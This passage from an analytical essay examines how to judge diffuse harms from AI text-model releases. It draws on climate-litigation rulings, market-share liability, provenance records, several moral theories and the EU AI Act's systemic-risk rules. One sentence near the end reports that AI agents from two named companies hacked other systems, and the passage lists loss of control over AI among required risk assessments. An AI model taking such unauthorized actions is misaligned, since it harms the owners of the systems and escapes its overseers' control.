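The court found a violation of Article 8, which it interpreted as giving individuals a right to effective state protection from serious effects of climate change. States have wide discretion over methods, but much less over whether to set adequate targets.

### Whether anyone is a victim of rising emissions

Mayer (2026), in *Victims in Climate Litigation*, argues that no individual is, strictly speaking, a victim of a failure to cut emissions. In law, a victim is someone whom another party's wrongful conduct has harmed fairly directly. A climate claimant has to connect three things to the harm:

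1. **A physical event, such as a flood.** How badly it hurts someone depends on where they live and how well the authorities prepared.
2. **Climate change.** Scientists can estimate how much more likely or severe it made this kind of event, but the weather is so chaotic that without climate change there would have been an entirely different sequence of events.
3. **The defendant's wrongful conduct.** One country or company adds very little to the total, and many of its emissions may not be wrongful.

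To illustrate the last step, Mayer supposes that bad policy raised the United Kingdom's carbon dioxide emissions by 10% in 2023, when they were 302 million tonnes. The excess would warm the planet by about one hundred-thousandth of a degree. The effects of that warming could matter when added up over the whole world, but it would have virtually no tangible effect on any particular person.

Mayer thinks that even an observer who knew everything could not find a victim, so the problem isn't just a lack of evidence. Similarly, if a government stops funding basic medical research, more people will probably die, but we can't name them without knowing which discoveries scientists would have made and whom the treatments would have cured.

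The fraud victims differ from the Swiss women in this respect. The company's model helped fraudsters ruin twenty particular people, and an all-knowing observer could name them, even though the victims can't prove the model's role. If readers gradually lose trust in the web, by contrast, there may be no fact about whose trust one company's articles destroyed. Mayer's argument is therefore much stronger against claims about the shared information supply than against claims about fraud.

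Mayer adds that if we count remote harms, we should also count remote benefits, and a supposed victim may turn out to have gained. A weak climate policy, for example, spares people some costs. Similarly, someone who loses two minutes to a text model but saves five hours by using it has gained overall.

Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States’ Positive Obligations*, criticises the court's reasoning after it let the association sue. The judges discussed causation at length and put forward the "real prospect" test, but they never applied it in the few pages where they decided that Switzerland had breached its duty. They also didn't ask whether further measures would place a disproportionate burden on the country. They found gaps in the law without showing how filling them would reduce the harm to anybody.

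Stoyanova thinks the duties were bound to remain abstract once the court had found no individual victim, because the judges then had no specific harm against which to test particular measures. They started with the need for states to act and derived a right from it, rather than starting with a person's interest.

In one of several defenses of the judgment, the legal philosopher George Letsas, whom Stoyanova quotes, suggests that the association was really suing for victims who can't yet sue for themselves. This reading would fit the ban on public-interest claims, but the court didn't state it. It also doesn't address Mayer's claim that such victims will never exist.

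A better reply is that the court described the state's duty as one of reducing risks, so a person might have a complaint about being left at greater risk even if nobody can trace an injury to the state. Anyone who thinks people have rights against risk can accept this. But Switzerland's failures add very little to any one person's risk, so the size of the contribution still matters.

The judges also worried that people would otherwise have no way to challenge obvious failures in court. Mayer calls this kind of argument circular because it assumes there are victims who need a remedy. That seems right. The need for a remedy is a good reason to allow public-interest cases, but it can't show that a particular person has been wronged.

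A defender could reply to Stoyanova that a state with no targets for six years can hardly expect its critics to identify the measure that would have worked. This is a fair answer about the missing law, but it is less convincing about the size of the cuts, where the costs to Swiss residents surely matter.

Later cases have not settled the dispute. By Mayer's count, the court dismissed four more climate applications in 2025 because the individuals couldn't show that they were victims, and it had not yet accepted anyone as a victim in a climate case. Mayer would rather let public bodies and some associations sue openly in the public interest, as several countries already do. A Paris tribunal awarded four organisations nominal damages because France had exceeded its legal carbon budget, but refused them compensation. A consumer group could bring a similar case against an AI company that broke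 a public rule, without claiming that any reader's rights were at stake.

### Breach without proof of damage

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, issued a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. An advisory opinion doesn't bind states as a judgment would. Two other international courts had recently reached similar conclusions about states' duties, and a request to a fourth was pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

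The International Court of Justice separated responsibility from compensation, which are often confused in climate cases. A state that breaks its obligations is responsible for the breach whether or not anyone can prove damage. To get compensation, however, a claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Some states had argued that such proof was impossible because climate change is diffuse, and others that courts should presume causation. The Court rejected both arguments and left courts to decide causation on the facts of each claim.

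It also said that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so any state may demand that another stop a breach. But a state that has suffered no injury can't claim compensation for itself. It can only ask the offender to compensate those who were injured.

The same distinction could apply to AI companies' duties. If a company owes the public a duty to take precautions, any citizen, or a body acting for citizens, might be able to demand that it adopt a safeguard to help prevent future frauds. Only people who had already lost money could claim compensation, and they would still have to prove what caused their loss.

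According to a University of Auckland commentary, one of the judges, Dalveer Bhandari, wrote a separate opinion that raised the possibility of recognising whole communities as victims and managing money for them through a trust fund. This might help because a community's losses are easier to establish than one person's, though someone would still have to decide who pays into the fund.

Both courts dealt with states, which have a duty to regulate companies. According to the International Court of Justice, a state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own failure, not for the companies' emissions. By analogy, a government that ignored AI-assisted fraud might violate its citizens' rights, but that wouldn't establish that any AI company had done so.

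Claims against companies have to go through national courts, where the results have been mixed. Mayer describes a German case in which a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE over the risk of a flood from a glacial lake. The court thought such a claim could succeed in principle but rejected this one on the facts. In November 2024 a Dutch appeal court accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but refused to order a particular cut, partly because other companies could take over fuel sales that Shell gave up. This pre-emption argument helped Shell, although the "drop in the ocean" defence had not helped Switzerland.

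### A right to a healthy environment

Claimants would have less to prove if they had a right to a healthy environment itself. The United Nations General Assembly recognised such a right in 2022. According to SDG News' *UN's Top Court Warns States Face Legal Consequences for Climate Harm*, the International Court of Justice said states must protect the climate to secure this right, among others. The European Court of Human Rights, however, declined to decide whether the growing recognition of this right creates a legal obligation, and stressed that the Convention protects people and not the environment as such.

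Montana's constitution contains a right of this kind. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), the state's supreme court let a group of young people challenge a policy of not assessing how projects such as coal mines would affect the climate. In Mayer's account, the court considered that every Montanan might be able to bring such a claim. Damage to the environment counted as an injury to their right, so nobody had to show a dangerous medical condition.

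A right to a healthy information environment could help readers in the same way. A reader would no longer have to argue that two minutes are serious enough to matter. But she would still have to show that the shared information supply had become unhealthy and that the company she was suing had failed in a duty to protect it.

### Paying by market share

American courts have developed another way to deal with missing proof. From the 1940s to 1971, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. Judith Sindell could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market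 share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

The invented case shows why courts might want such a rule. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must prove that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. With five companies of equal size, the chance that any one company's model wrote the message is 20%. Each company would therefore win every case, and the 100 victims would get nothing, even though one of the five models certainly contributed to each loss.

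Under market-share liability, a victim who loses $50,000 receives $10,000 from each company. One company then pays

100 victims × $10,000 = $1 million a year.

A company with a fifth of the market in effect pays for 20 of the 100 losses, the same amount it would pay if investigators could trace its 20 victims and it gave each of them $50,000. It can't reduce this to two losses by arguing that its rivals would have made the sales instead. The same was true of DES, since a pharmacist who couldn't get one manufacturer's pills would have supplied another's.

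A rights theorist might be troubled that each victim still gets 80% of her money from companies whose models didn't harm her. One defence is that over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it causes, so only the matching of companies to victims is wrong. Another is that the companies are paying for the risk they imposed. New York's highest court moved towards this second view in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), when it made DES manufacturers pay even if they could prove they hadn't made the pills a particular mother took. But that view makes it hard to explain why people who faced the same risk but weren't harmed get nothing.

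Market-share liability only excuses a plaintiff from proving which company made the product that harmed her. Sindell still had to show that DES had caused her illness and that the manufacturers were at fault. A fraud victim would likewise have to show that AI helped to write the message and that the companies should have done more to prevent such frauds. If releasing the models was permissible and the companies took every reasonable precaution, a court that requires fault would have no reason to make them pay.

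The rule also gives a company little financial reason to be careful on its own. Suppose one company adopts the safeguard and blocks ten frauds, but nine of them move to its rivals' models, so the total falls only from 100 to 99. If investigators could trace every fraud, the company's bill would fall from $1 million to $500,000. Under market-share liability, it falls only to $990,000. If all five companies adopt the safeguard, the total falls to 50 and each company's bill falls by half, so each has a strong financial reason to want the others to adopt it too.

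### How text differs from pills and carbon dioxide

Market share was a good measure of harm for DES because the manufacturers used the same formula, but other products vary too much. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers, partly because guns are not identical and their makers sold them in ways that created different risks.

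Text models are more like handguns in this respect. Two companies could have the same number of users while one company's model was used in five frauds a year and the other's in 35. If each had to pay for 20 frauds, the careful company would overpay by $750,000 and the careless one would underpay by the same amount.

Responsibility for carbon dioxide is much easier to divide than responsibility for AI-generated text, because a tonne from a hospital warms the planet as much as a tonne from a yacht, and states already report how much they emit. The International Court of Justice relied on such figures when it said that scientists can determine each state's contribution. Text has no comparable unit, since one convincing message from a fake bank can ruin someone while a thousand accurate translations may do no harm.

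The European judges also had undisputed evidence, above all the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. The judges identified four causal links, which the table applies to AI-generated text.

| Link | Climate change | AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| From the source to the shared damage | IPCC reports, which no government in the case disputed | Good estimates of how much text there is, but little evidence of lost trust or accuracy |
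| From the shared damage to people | More illness and death in heatwaves | Effects on readers mostly unmeasured |
| From one party's failure to one person's risk | Real but indirect | Direct for some frauds, indirect for the web as a whole |
| One party's share of the total | National emissions figures | No public figures for each company |

Machine-written text can also improve the information supply. Carbon dioxide is a by-product of generating electricity, so a country can cut emissions and keep its electricity. The benefits and harms of machine-written text both come from the text itself, so a rule that cut everyone's output by a fifth would remove useful explanations along with the junk.

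The European court faulted Switzerland for failing to set a national limit on emissions. A government that set a similar limit on machine-written text could well violate someone else's rights, because text is also speech. Unlike a limit on a printing press's emissions, a limit on text affects what a newspaper may publish. Article 10 of the Convention that protects the Swiss women also protects freedom of expression.

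Some of the duties in the Swiss case transfer more easily to AI because a government could meet them without restricting what anyone writes. The European Court of Human Rights said that governments must publish information about the risks people face and take account of the views of those affected. Smuha proposes similar measures for AI.

### What provenance records could prove

Provenance records show where a piece of text came from. A company that hosts its model could keep a copy or a short digital fingerprint of each output. It could also build a watermark into the text, a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. An investigator could then compare a scam message with the records of all five companies.

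A match would give a fraud victim the proof she lacks, and she could claim the full $50,000 from one company instead of $10,000 from each. It would also give companies a better reason to adopt safeguards, because each would pay for the frauds committed with its own model. A careful company could use its records to clear itself, as *Sindell* allowed manufacturers to do.

Even incomplete records might help a court divide the damages. Suppose investigators can trace 50 of the 100 frauds, and four of those involved one company's model. If the other 50 follow the same pattern, the company is responsible for about 8% of the total and should pay $400,000 a year instead of $1 million. But the other 50 may well follow a different pattern, because fraudsters who want to avoid detection will choose models that leave no record. The untraced frauds therefore probably come disproportionately from downloaded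 weights.

Courts could also encourage companies to keep records. The European Court of Human Rights relaxes its usual demands for proof when only the government has the relevant information. Similarly, if a company that hosts a model could easily have kept records but chose not to, a national court could assume that those records would have hurt the company's case. This would be harder to justify for a developer that published its model's weights and so had no outputs to record.

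Even when the records work, a fraudster can rewrite a message until it no longer matches them, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that a model wasn't involved. A match shows that a model wrote the words, but not that those words persuaded the victim to send the money, or that the company should have prevented it. If the fraudster asked for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, even a careful company might have seen nothing wrong with the request.

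Provenance is much less useful to readers who lose time or trust. If every web page were labeled with the model that wrote it, researchers could measure each company's share of the text but not its share of the damage, because a company whose models wrote a tenth of the pages might be responsible for most of the harmful ones, or for none.

Keeping records also puts users at risk. People ask text models for help with medical letters, complaints about their employers and political pamphlets, and a government or a thief could misuse a permanent archive of the results. Fingerprints are safer than full copies, but someone who already has a pamphlet could still use them to find out who produced it. Deleting the records after thirty days would protect users better, but a victim who discovered the fraud after two months would have nothing to compare with the message.

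## How other moral frameworks judge the same release

A fraud victim who can't trace a message to one model may be unable to prove that a company violated her rights, and a reader who loses two minutes may have no right against such a small loss. Either could still think the company acted wrongly. Several moral theories can support that judgement without identifying a victim or tracing a message, but each faces its own difficulties when applied to the release in the invented case.

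### Cost-benefit reasoning

In a cost-benefit analysis, economists put a price on every effect of each option and favour the option with the best total. Bognar (2024) explains in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* how they price deaths. If workers accept an extra $900 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $9 million for one expected death. Economists therefore value a "statistical life" at $9 million. They don't need to know who will die, so they can price statistical harm as easily as any other kind.

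The table applies this method to one company's release, with an hour of anyone's time priced at $20.

| Per year | Company's share | Marginal difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time that users save | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Time that everyone loses | $67 million | $6.7 million |
| Savings lost to fraud | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Net benefit | $1.93 billion | $193 million |

Kagan and others who judge an act by the difference it makes would use the second column, but the release passes either way.

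The release passes a cost-benefit test too easily. At $20 an hour, the $50,000 that each victim loses is worth only 2,500 hours, an eighth of the 20,000 hours assumed earlier, so the release would still pass if it ruined 38,000 people a year. Even with the higher figure, it would pass with up to about 4,800 victims, because other people's convenience would outweigh their ruin. Analysts can reduce the problem by giving extra weight to losses that fall on vulnerable people. But John Rawls raised a more basic objection, that adding up costs and benefits ignores the separateness of persons. The five hours a user gains can make up for the two minutes she loses, but they don't compensate a stranger who loses his savings.

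Bognar defends cost-benefit analysis partly by attacking the idea that some harms are too small to count against a grave one. Suppose a lockdown would save an old person from losing 5 units of well-being, but make a young person lose 0.1 units a year for 49 years. Each year's loss seems trivial beside a death, yet together they come to 4.9 units. This is a good reason to add up losses within one person's life. It has little force when the losses are spread across readers of the web, because a reader losing two minutes a year would need 600,000 years to lose 20,000 hours.

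The verdict also depends on effects that nobody has measured. If the company's text took an hour a year from each person (only about ten seconds a day) instead of two minutes, the losses would exceed the gains and the release would fail. The table leaves out lost trust and lost variety because nobody knows how to value them.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how much such assumptions matter even for security risks, which are easier to count than lost trust. Commey compares four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders: keeping it hosted, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. Each policy was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested. Hosting was best in 18% of them, but that share fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the ranges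 of the assumptions and rose to 32% when the ranges were widened. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows which combination is closest to the truth.

### Whether every developer could act on the same policy

Kantians ask whether someone could still achieve their purpose if everybody acted on the same policy. Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, sets out Christine Korsgaard's version of this test. Suppose I plan to get money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who wanted money did this, nobody would believe such promises and I would get nothing. My plan works only if other people behave better than I do, so I am making an exception of myself.

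Wieland applies the test to a thousand people who fish in a polluted lake and have agreed to clean it. One person's cleaning won't decide whether the fish survive, so each of them seems better off staying at home. But someone who stays at home still wants fish, and there would be none if everyone did the same. Staying at home therefore fails the test even if nobody can show that it harmed anyone, which makes the test attractive for harms that are imperceptible or untraceable.

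The result for an AI company depends heavily on how we describe its policy.

| The company's policy | What happens if every developer adopts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To make money, release a text model without safeguards | All five can still sell access | Passes |
| To sell text that people trust, leave the safeguards to rivals | Nobody has safeguards, and people may stop trusting the text | Fails if trust collapses |
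| To win customers, build the best model we can | All five compete, and any of them can still win | Passes |

All three descriptions could be true of the same company. The first passes because the company's income doesn't depend on its rivals' restraint. Korsgaard's version of the test also counts a company's unstated purposes, and most companies that sell text presumably want people to trust it. But the verdict then depends on predicting when trust would collapse, and the test was supposed to avoid relying on such predictions.

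The test can also fail innocent plans because of how they are described. If I plan to play tennis on Sunday morning because the courts are empty then, my plan fails, since the courts would be full if everyone did the same. Wieland's solution is to ask whether I care what other people want. I do nothing wrong if I would play at another time when too many others wanted Sunday morning. By contrast, people who refuse to clean the lake usually refuse whether or not the others would also rather stay at home. By this standard, a company could leave safeguards to its rivals if they were glad to provide them, but rivals who also want to save money are unlikely to be.

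The third description treats the release as a fair competition. Wieland accepts that runners may all try to win a race that only one can win. But only runners can lose a race, and many of the people who lose from the release never entered the competition.

A company that doesn't care about the state of the web can also pass the test, because none of its own purposes would fail. Wieland contrasts this approach with the philosopher Maike Albertzart's view that we should cooperate because we shouldn't leave it to others to solve other people's problems. Albertzart bases this view on imperfect duties, which require us to adopt an aim, such as helping people, but leave us some choice about how and when to pursue it. In *Cooperation* (2024), Wieland similarly argues that people who don't want the shared result must sometimes cooperate for the sake of those who do.

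Albertzart's answer works better for AI releases. It applies whether or not one company's precautions make a perceptible difference, and the company can't make the release permissible by redescribing its policy. If it never spends anything on helping people find reliable information or avoid fraud, it plainly hasn't adopted either aim. On this view, the release is permissible if the company takes serious precautions and wrong otherwise.

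It is much harder to say how much the company must do. For climate change, *A Kantian Justification of Fair Shares Climate Ethics and Imperfect Duties* (2026) proposes a duty to keep one's emissions to an equal share. An equal share of machine-written text would mean little, since text has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. An imperfect duty also gives a victim no claim to any particular precaution, and it doesn't determine how much more a company must do if its model ruins 20,000 people instead of 20.

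### Freedom from arbitrary power

Wieland's proposal resembles an argument by the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld about a dictator who subjects people to dangerous medical experiments. One person sincerely consents, but the dictator would have gone ahead anyway, and Kleingeld thinks the dictator still wrongs that person. Philosophical republicans make a similar complaint, since they hold that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them.

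The philosopher Philip Pettit defines one person as dominating another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) illustrates domination with a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment.

The complaint against the release is that a few companies change the conditions in which everyone reads and writes, without having to answer to the people affected. The 80 million people who don't use this company's model have no say in its safeguards and can't switch to a web without its text. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that AI developers have uncontrolled power over people in areas such as healthcare because developers make the important decisions, the systems are too opaque for others to hold anyone accountable, and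 wider social structures leave the people affected with little power to object. A slave with a kind master is still not free, and in the same way the complaint stands even though the release saves thirty hours for every hour lost.

However, Pettit counts something as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. In Hamilton's example, I do you no injustice if I unknowingly take your favourite seat on the Metro before you board. The company doesn't intend to waste anyone's time either. Hamilton's main cases, targeted advertising and social media algorithms, fit the definition better because companies design them to influence people.

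A republican could reply that the power to interfere is enough, even if it is never used. A company that could quietly slant its model's answers to 20 million users has that power. This is a serious complaint, but it concerns what the company might do to its users, not the fraud and poor text that its release already causes. One company also has little power over the state of the web, since its rivals would replace 90% of the harm if it held back. The five companies have that power together, but they don't act jointly.

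Other objections apply to republicanism in general. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses Gerald Gaus's criticism that the theory treats barely felt constraints as sources of unfreedom. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. An agency powerful enough to control what five companies' models may write could similarly dominate the people who write with those models.

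Republicans don't have to oppose AI. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automation could reduce domination in the right conditions, because an algorithm has no will and decisions would depend less on an official's mood. A bank's customers would still need a way to challenge its decisions. For the release, republicans would probably ask for outside audits and a way for non-users to contest the company's choices. But a company could accept these demands and release the same model, and twenty people a year could still lose their savings.

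### Acting before the evidence is complete

Supporters of precaution focus on what the company doesn't know. As *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes it, the precautionary principle supports intervention before there is conclusive evidence of a risk, and often requires people to prove an activity is safe before they begin. The principle began in environmental protection, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

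No company could prove that a text model will never help a fraudster, so a strict demand for proof of safety would forbid every release. It would also forbid many of the alternatives, because withholding a model carries risks too. Without the model, for example, someone might fail to understand a letter from a hospital. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle.

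A more usable version would apply when a release could credibly do serious damage that would be hard to reverse. The developer should then take affordable steps to prevent the damage without waiting for proof that it will occur, and drop them if evidence shows they aren't needed. The company could host its model for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights, since it can withdraw a hosted model but not a downloaded one.

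This version adds little to the case against fraud, because everyone already expects the fraud to happen. It matters more for the shared information supply, where damage might stay small until the volume of text passes some limit. Suppose there is a small chance that the release would destroy readers' trust and cost each of 100 million people ten hours a year for ten years. That is 10 billion hours. If the company spent a year testing the model before release, its users would lose 10 million hours, because rivals would provide the rest of the benefit. If the testing would reliably reveal the danger in time, it would be worth the delay whenever the chance was greater than

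10 million ÷ 10 billion = 1 in 1,000.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues in general terms that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes support precaution. But nobody knows whether the real chance of harm here is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. And if rivals' models would destroy the same trust anyway, the company would achieve very little by delaying.

Withholding a model can also delay the wrong people. In Commey's model, a group that can't use the withheld model looks for a substitute, and the chance that it has found one after *t* years is

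1 − e^(−λt),

where λ measures how quickly the group tends to find substitutes. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the model would therefore help more defenders than attackers. The result can easily go the other way, and in another of Commey's examples a release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. Commey also treats casual misusers separately, because they have few other routes to a similar model and so gain the most from a public release.

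In the invented case, fraudsters and the banks trying to stop them can both turn to four other companies, so one company's restraint doesn't delay either group for long. Precaution makes more sense for a company whose model can do something its rivals' models can't.

### What a responsible developer notices

Virtue ethicists ask how someone of good character would act in the company's position. A responsible developer would notice that some reviewers might lose a week even though the average loss is two minutes, and would find out whether fraudsters were targeting recently widowed people.

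A responsible developer would also not exploit victims' inability to trace the harm. For example, a company that hosts its model could delete all its records mainly so that nobody could connect it to a fraud, and say it did so to protect users' privacy. Sometimes privacy would be the real reason. A useful test is whether the company would take the same precautions if investigators could trace every fraud.

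The company may also be exploiting trust that other people have built. A message from a fake bank works because most messages from banks are genuine, and an unchecked article can earn advertising money because readers expect articles to be checked. In *Why Participate in Pro-Environmental Action?*, Leist (2014) offers a related account in which people become responsible by taking advantage of collective action, though it is not a form of virtue ethics.

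But good character doesn't determine how much to spend on safeguards, and two conscientious developers could easily disagree. It is also unclear whether a company has a character apart from its staff, who come and go. A company might take people's interests seriously and still ruin twenty of them a year, and its concern would be little comfort to them.

### Mixed views

Since each view misses something, the most natural approach is to combine them, using rights to protect people from grave and identifiable wrongs and justice or overall welfare to govern the diffuse effects. In an essay for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, Risse proposes treating rights as side constraints where the stakes are asymmetric and irreversible, such as when people could lose their liberty or essential benefits.

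Bognar takes the steps in the opposite order. Policymakers first use cost-benefit analysis to find the most promising policies, then choose among them with a presumption in favour of civil liberties. If a strict rule and a lax one come out nearly equal in that analysis, they should choose the lax one, even if it is slightly worse. For example, a government might find that licensing everyone who publishes AI text does slightly more good than making companies close junk accounts. It should still choose the account closures, because they restrict far less speech.

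Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, find that none of five classic social contract theories is enough to govern AI. They combine Hobbes's concern with accountability, Locke's with rights, Rousseau's with participation, Rawls's with fairness and Nozick's with protection from coercion. This combination still needs a way to settle conflicts between its parts. For example, fairness to people who can't afford reliable news might support a limit on machine-written text, but a follower of Nozick would probably call the limit coercive.

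The same problem arises when one release wastes a little of everyone's time and also ruins twenty people. A mixed view needs a way to decide when rights take precedence over welfare.

One possibility is that rights override the weighing of harms and benefits only when we can identify the victim. The company would then have to protect the residents of a care home once the company's staff knew that a customer was targeting them, but it could weigh the harm to the twenty unknown victims against the benefits of the release. This seems arbitrary, because an unknown victim loses just as much. It also rewards a company for not finding out who is at risk.

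If rights instead override cost-benefit analysis whenever the harm is grave, they protect the unknown victims too. Suppose a new safeguard would prevent ten of the twenty frauds but take each user a minute a year. The users would lose 333,000 hours in total, while the ten people's savings are worth 200,000 hours, so the safeguard would fail a cost-benefit test. Someone who gives priority to grave harms would still require it, because nobody should lose their savings to spare someone else a minute. But they would also have to require a safeguard that took an hour from each user, or 20 million hours in total, because losing an hour is still trivial compared with losing one's savings.

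We could avoid both results by counting each victim's loss twice. The ten people's savings would then be worth 400,000 hours, enough to justify taking a minute from each user but not an hour. This compromise is sensible, but it is cost-benefit analysis with extra weight for serious losses and doesn't rely on rights.

It seems better to ask what the company is deciding than to sort its victims into two groups. A company deciding whether to release a general model can't separate the people who will be ruined from the people who will benefit, so it has to weigh total harms against total benefits, give extra weight to ruin, and plan to compensate the victims. But when it decides whether to keep a known fraudster's account open, it can protect particular people without taking the model away from other users, so those people's rights should settle the matter, however much the account earns.

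A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop a known fraud by closing the user's account. As with Frick's test of each stage, the company must therefore show that publishing the weights does enough good, beyond what hosting the model would do, to justify giving up that power.

### How the views compare

The table compares these views with the claim-rights approach on each kind of diffuse harm.

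| View | Statistical harm | Aggregate harm | Untraceable harm | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-rights | Counts if imposing a small risk can infringe a right | Hard to find a right-holder | Victims may have a claim they can't prove | Who owed what to whom, and who caused the loss |
| Cost-benefit | Counts in proportion to the risk | Counts in full if someone can price it | No obstacle if the totals are known | Size and price of every effect, and what rivals would do |
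| Kantian | Wrong to ignore, but numbers matter little | Wrong to leave it all to others | No obstacle | The company's policy and purposes |
| Republican | Matters if people can't contest the risk | Matters if a few firms control shared conditions | No obstacle to a complaint about power | Who holds power and who can check it |
| Precaution | Adds little if the risk is well known | Strongest where damage may be sudden and lasting | Acts without waiting for proof of cause | A credible danger, and the risks of holding back |
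| Virtue | A good developer looks for those most at risk | A good developer doesn't exploit shared trust | A good developer doesn't hide behind it | What the company knew, and why it acted |
| Mixed | Weighed at release, with extra weight for ruin | Weighed with the benefits | Rights apply once the company knows of a particular fraud | Both the totals and the facts about particular decisions |

The moral views that can quantify diffuse harm need figures that nobody has. A regulator couldn't find out how many hours web readers have lost because of a company's model, though it could fairly easily find out whether the company closes fraudsters' accounts, keeps records or lets outsiders challenge its decisions.

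## What current release rules count as harm

EU regulators now have the legal power to check what AI companies do. The EU AI Act, the most detailed law on AI releases, applies to any company that puts models on the EU market, wherever it is based. Like the other current rules, it reflects a view about which harms matter and who may complain about them.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The Act's main rules on releases concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every company that provides such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. These duties do little for fraud victims or readers. The duties that might protect them apply only to models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act's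 *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models.

A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
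2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
3. It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

Lawmakers listed society separately from fundamental rights, which suggests they thought a release could damage society without violating anyone's rights. Smuha makes the same point by distinguishing individual from societal harm. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content as examples of systemic risk. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties. A company may therefore have to assess damage to the shared information supply even if no reader has a claim-right against it.

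The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but doesn't specify whether that means the probability for each person or for the whole community. In the invented case, one company's release gives each of 100 million people a 1 in 5 million chance of losing their savings, so someone will almost certainly lose theirs. Because the Act addresses effects at scale, the community's risk seems more relevant. On that reading, a regulator would count about twenty losses rather than 100 million tiny risks.

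The second condition, an impact on the EU market, causes more trouble. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that false information can damage democratic debate without having much effect on any market. They prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the EU market's legal framework, so that serious damage to rights counts as an impact on the market, but they admit that the wording doesn't settle the matter.

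Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It soon sent information requests to more than 30 companies, after several hacking incidents involving AI models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had hacked other systems. These incidents can be traced to known companies, so they don't show whether the Commission would act on a diffuse harm.

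### The gap in the Code of Practice

Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the duties on general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify for themselves any other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

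Hacker and colleagues call this a fundamental-rights gap. The Code mentions discrimination and false output among the things a company should consider, but neither is on its list of four systemic risks. Companies may therefore concentrate on those four and conclude that other risks aren't systemic.

Companies still can't ignore fundamental rights, because the Act covers threats to them and the Commission's statement in August 2026 named those threats alongside the four listed risks. But each company makes the first judgement about its own model, so it matters that companies have much less guidance on rights than on weapons.

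Even if the Code put fundamental rights on the list, some diffuse harms would remain outside it. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to the murder of children. A rights assessment would help people like him, because he is a named victim with a strong interest in his reputation. It would do little for a reader who loses two minutes a year and may have no right against that loss. The words "society as a whole" are more useful to her, if someone defines what counts as damage to society.

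### Risks that only the most advanced models add

The definition's first condition, that a risk be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, may exclude even more. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read "specific".

- **A kind of risk that only those models pose.** Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **A level of risk that is significantly higher in those models.** Help with biological weapons would qualify if the newest models gave attackers much more of it.
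- **A risk from abilities that those models have, even if older ones have them too.** Writing text is such an ability, so false text could qualify.

They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, and the threshold of 10^25 calculations would make little sense if ordinary text-writing were enough to qualify.

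False output shows what follows from the second reading. One study they cite found false information in 40% of GPT-3.5's answers and 29% of GPT-4's. Both models are now old, but other studies also found that errors became rarer as models improved. A regulator who looks only at the error rate would conclude that the more advanced model adds no risk.

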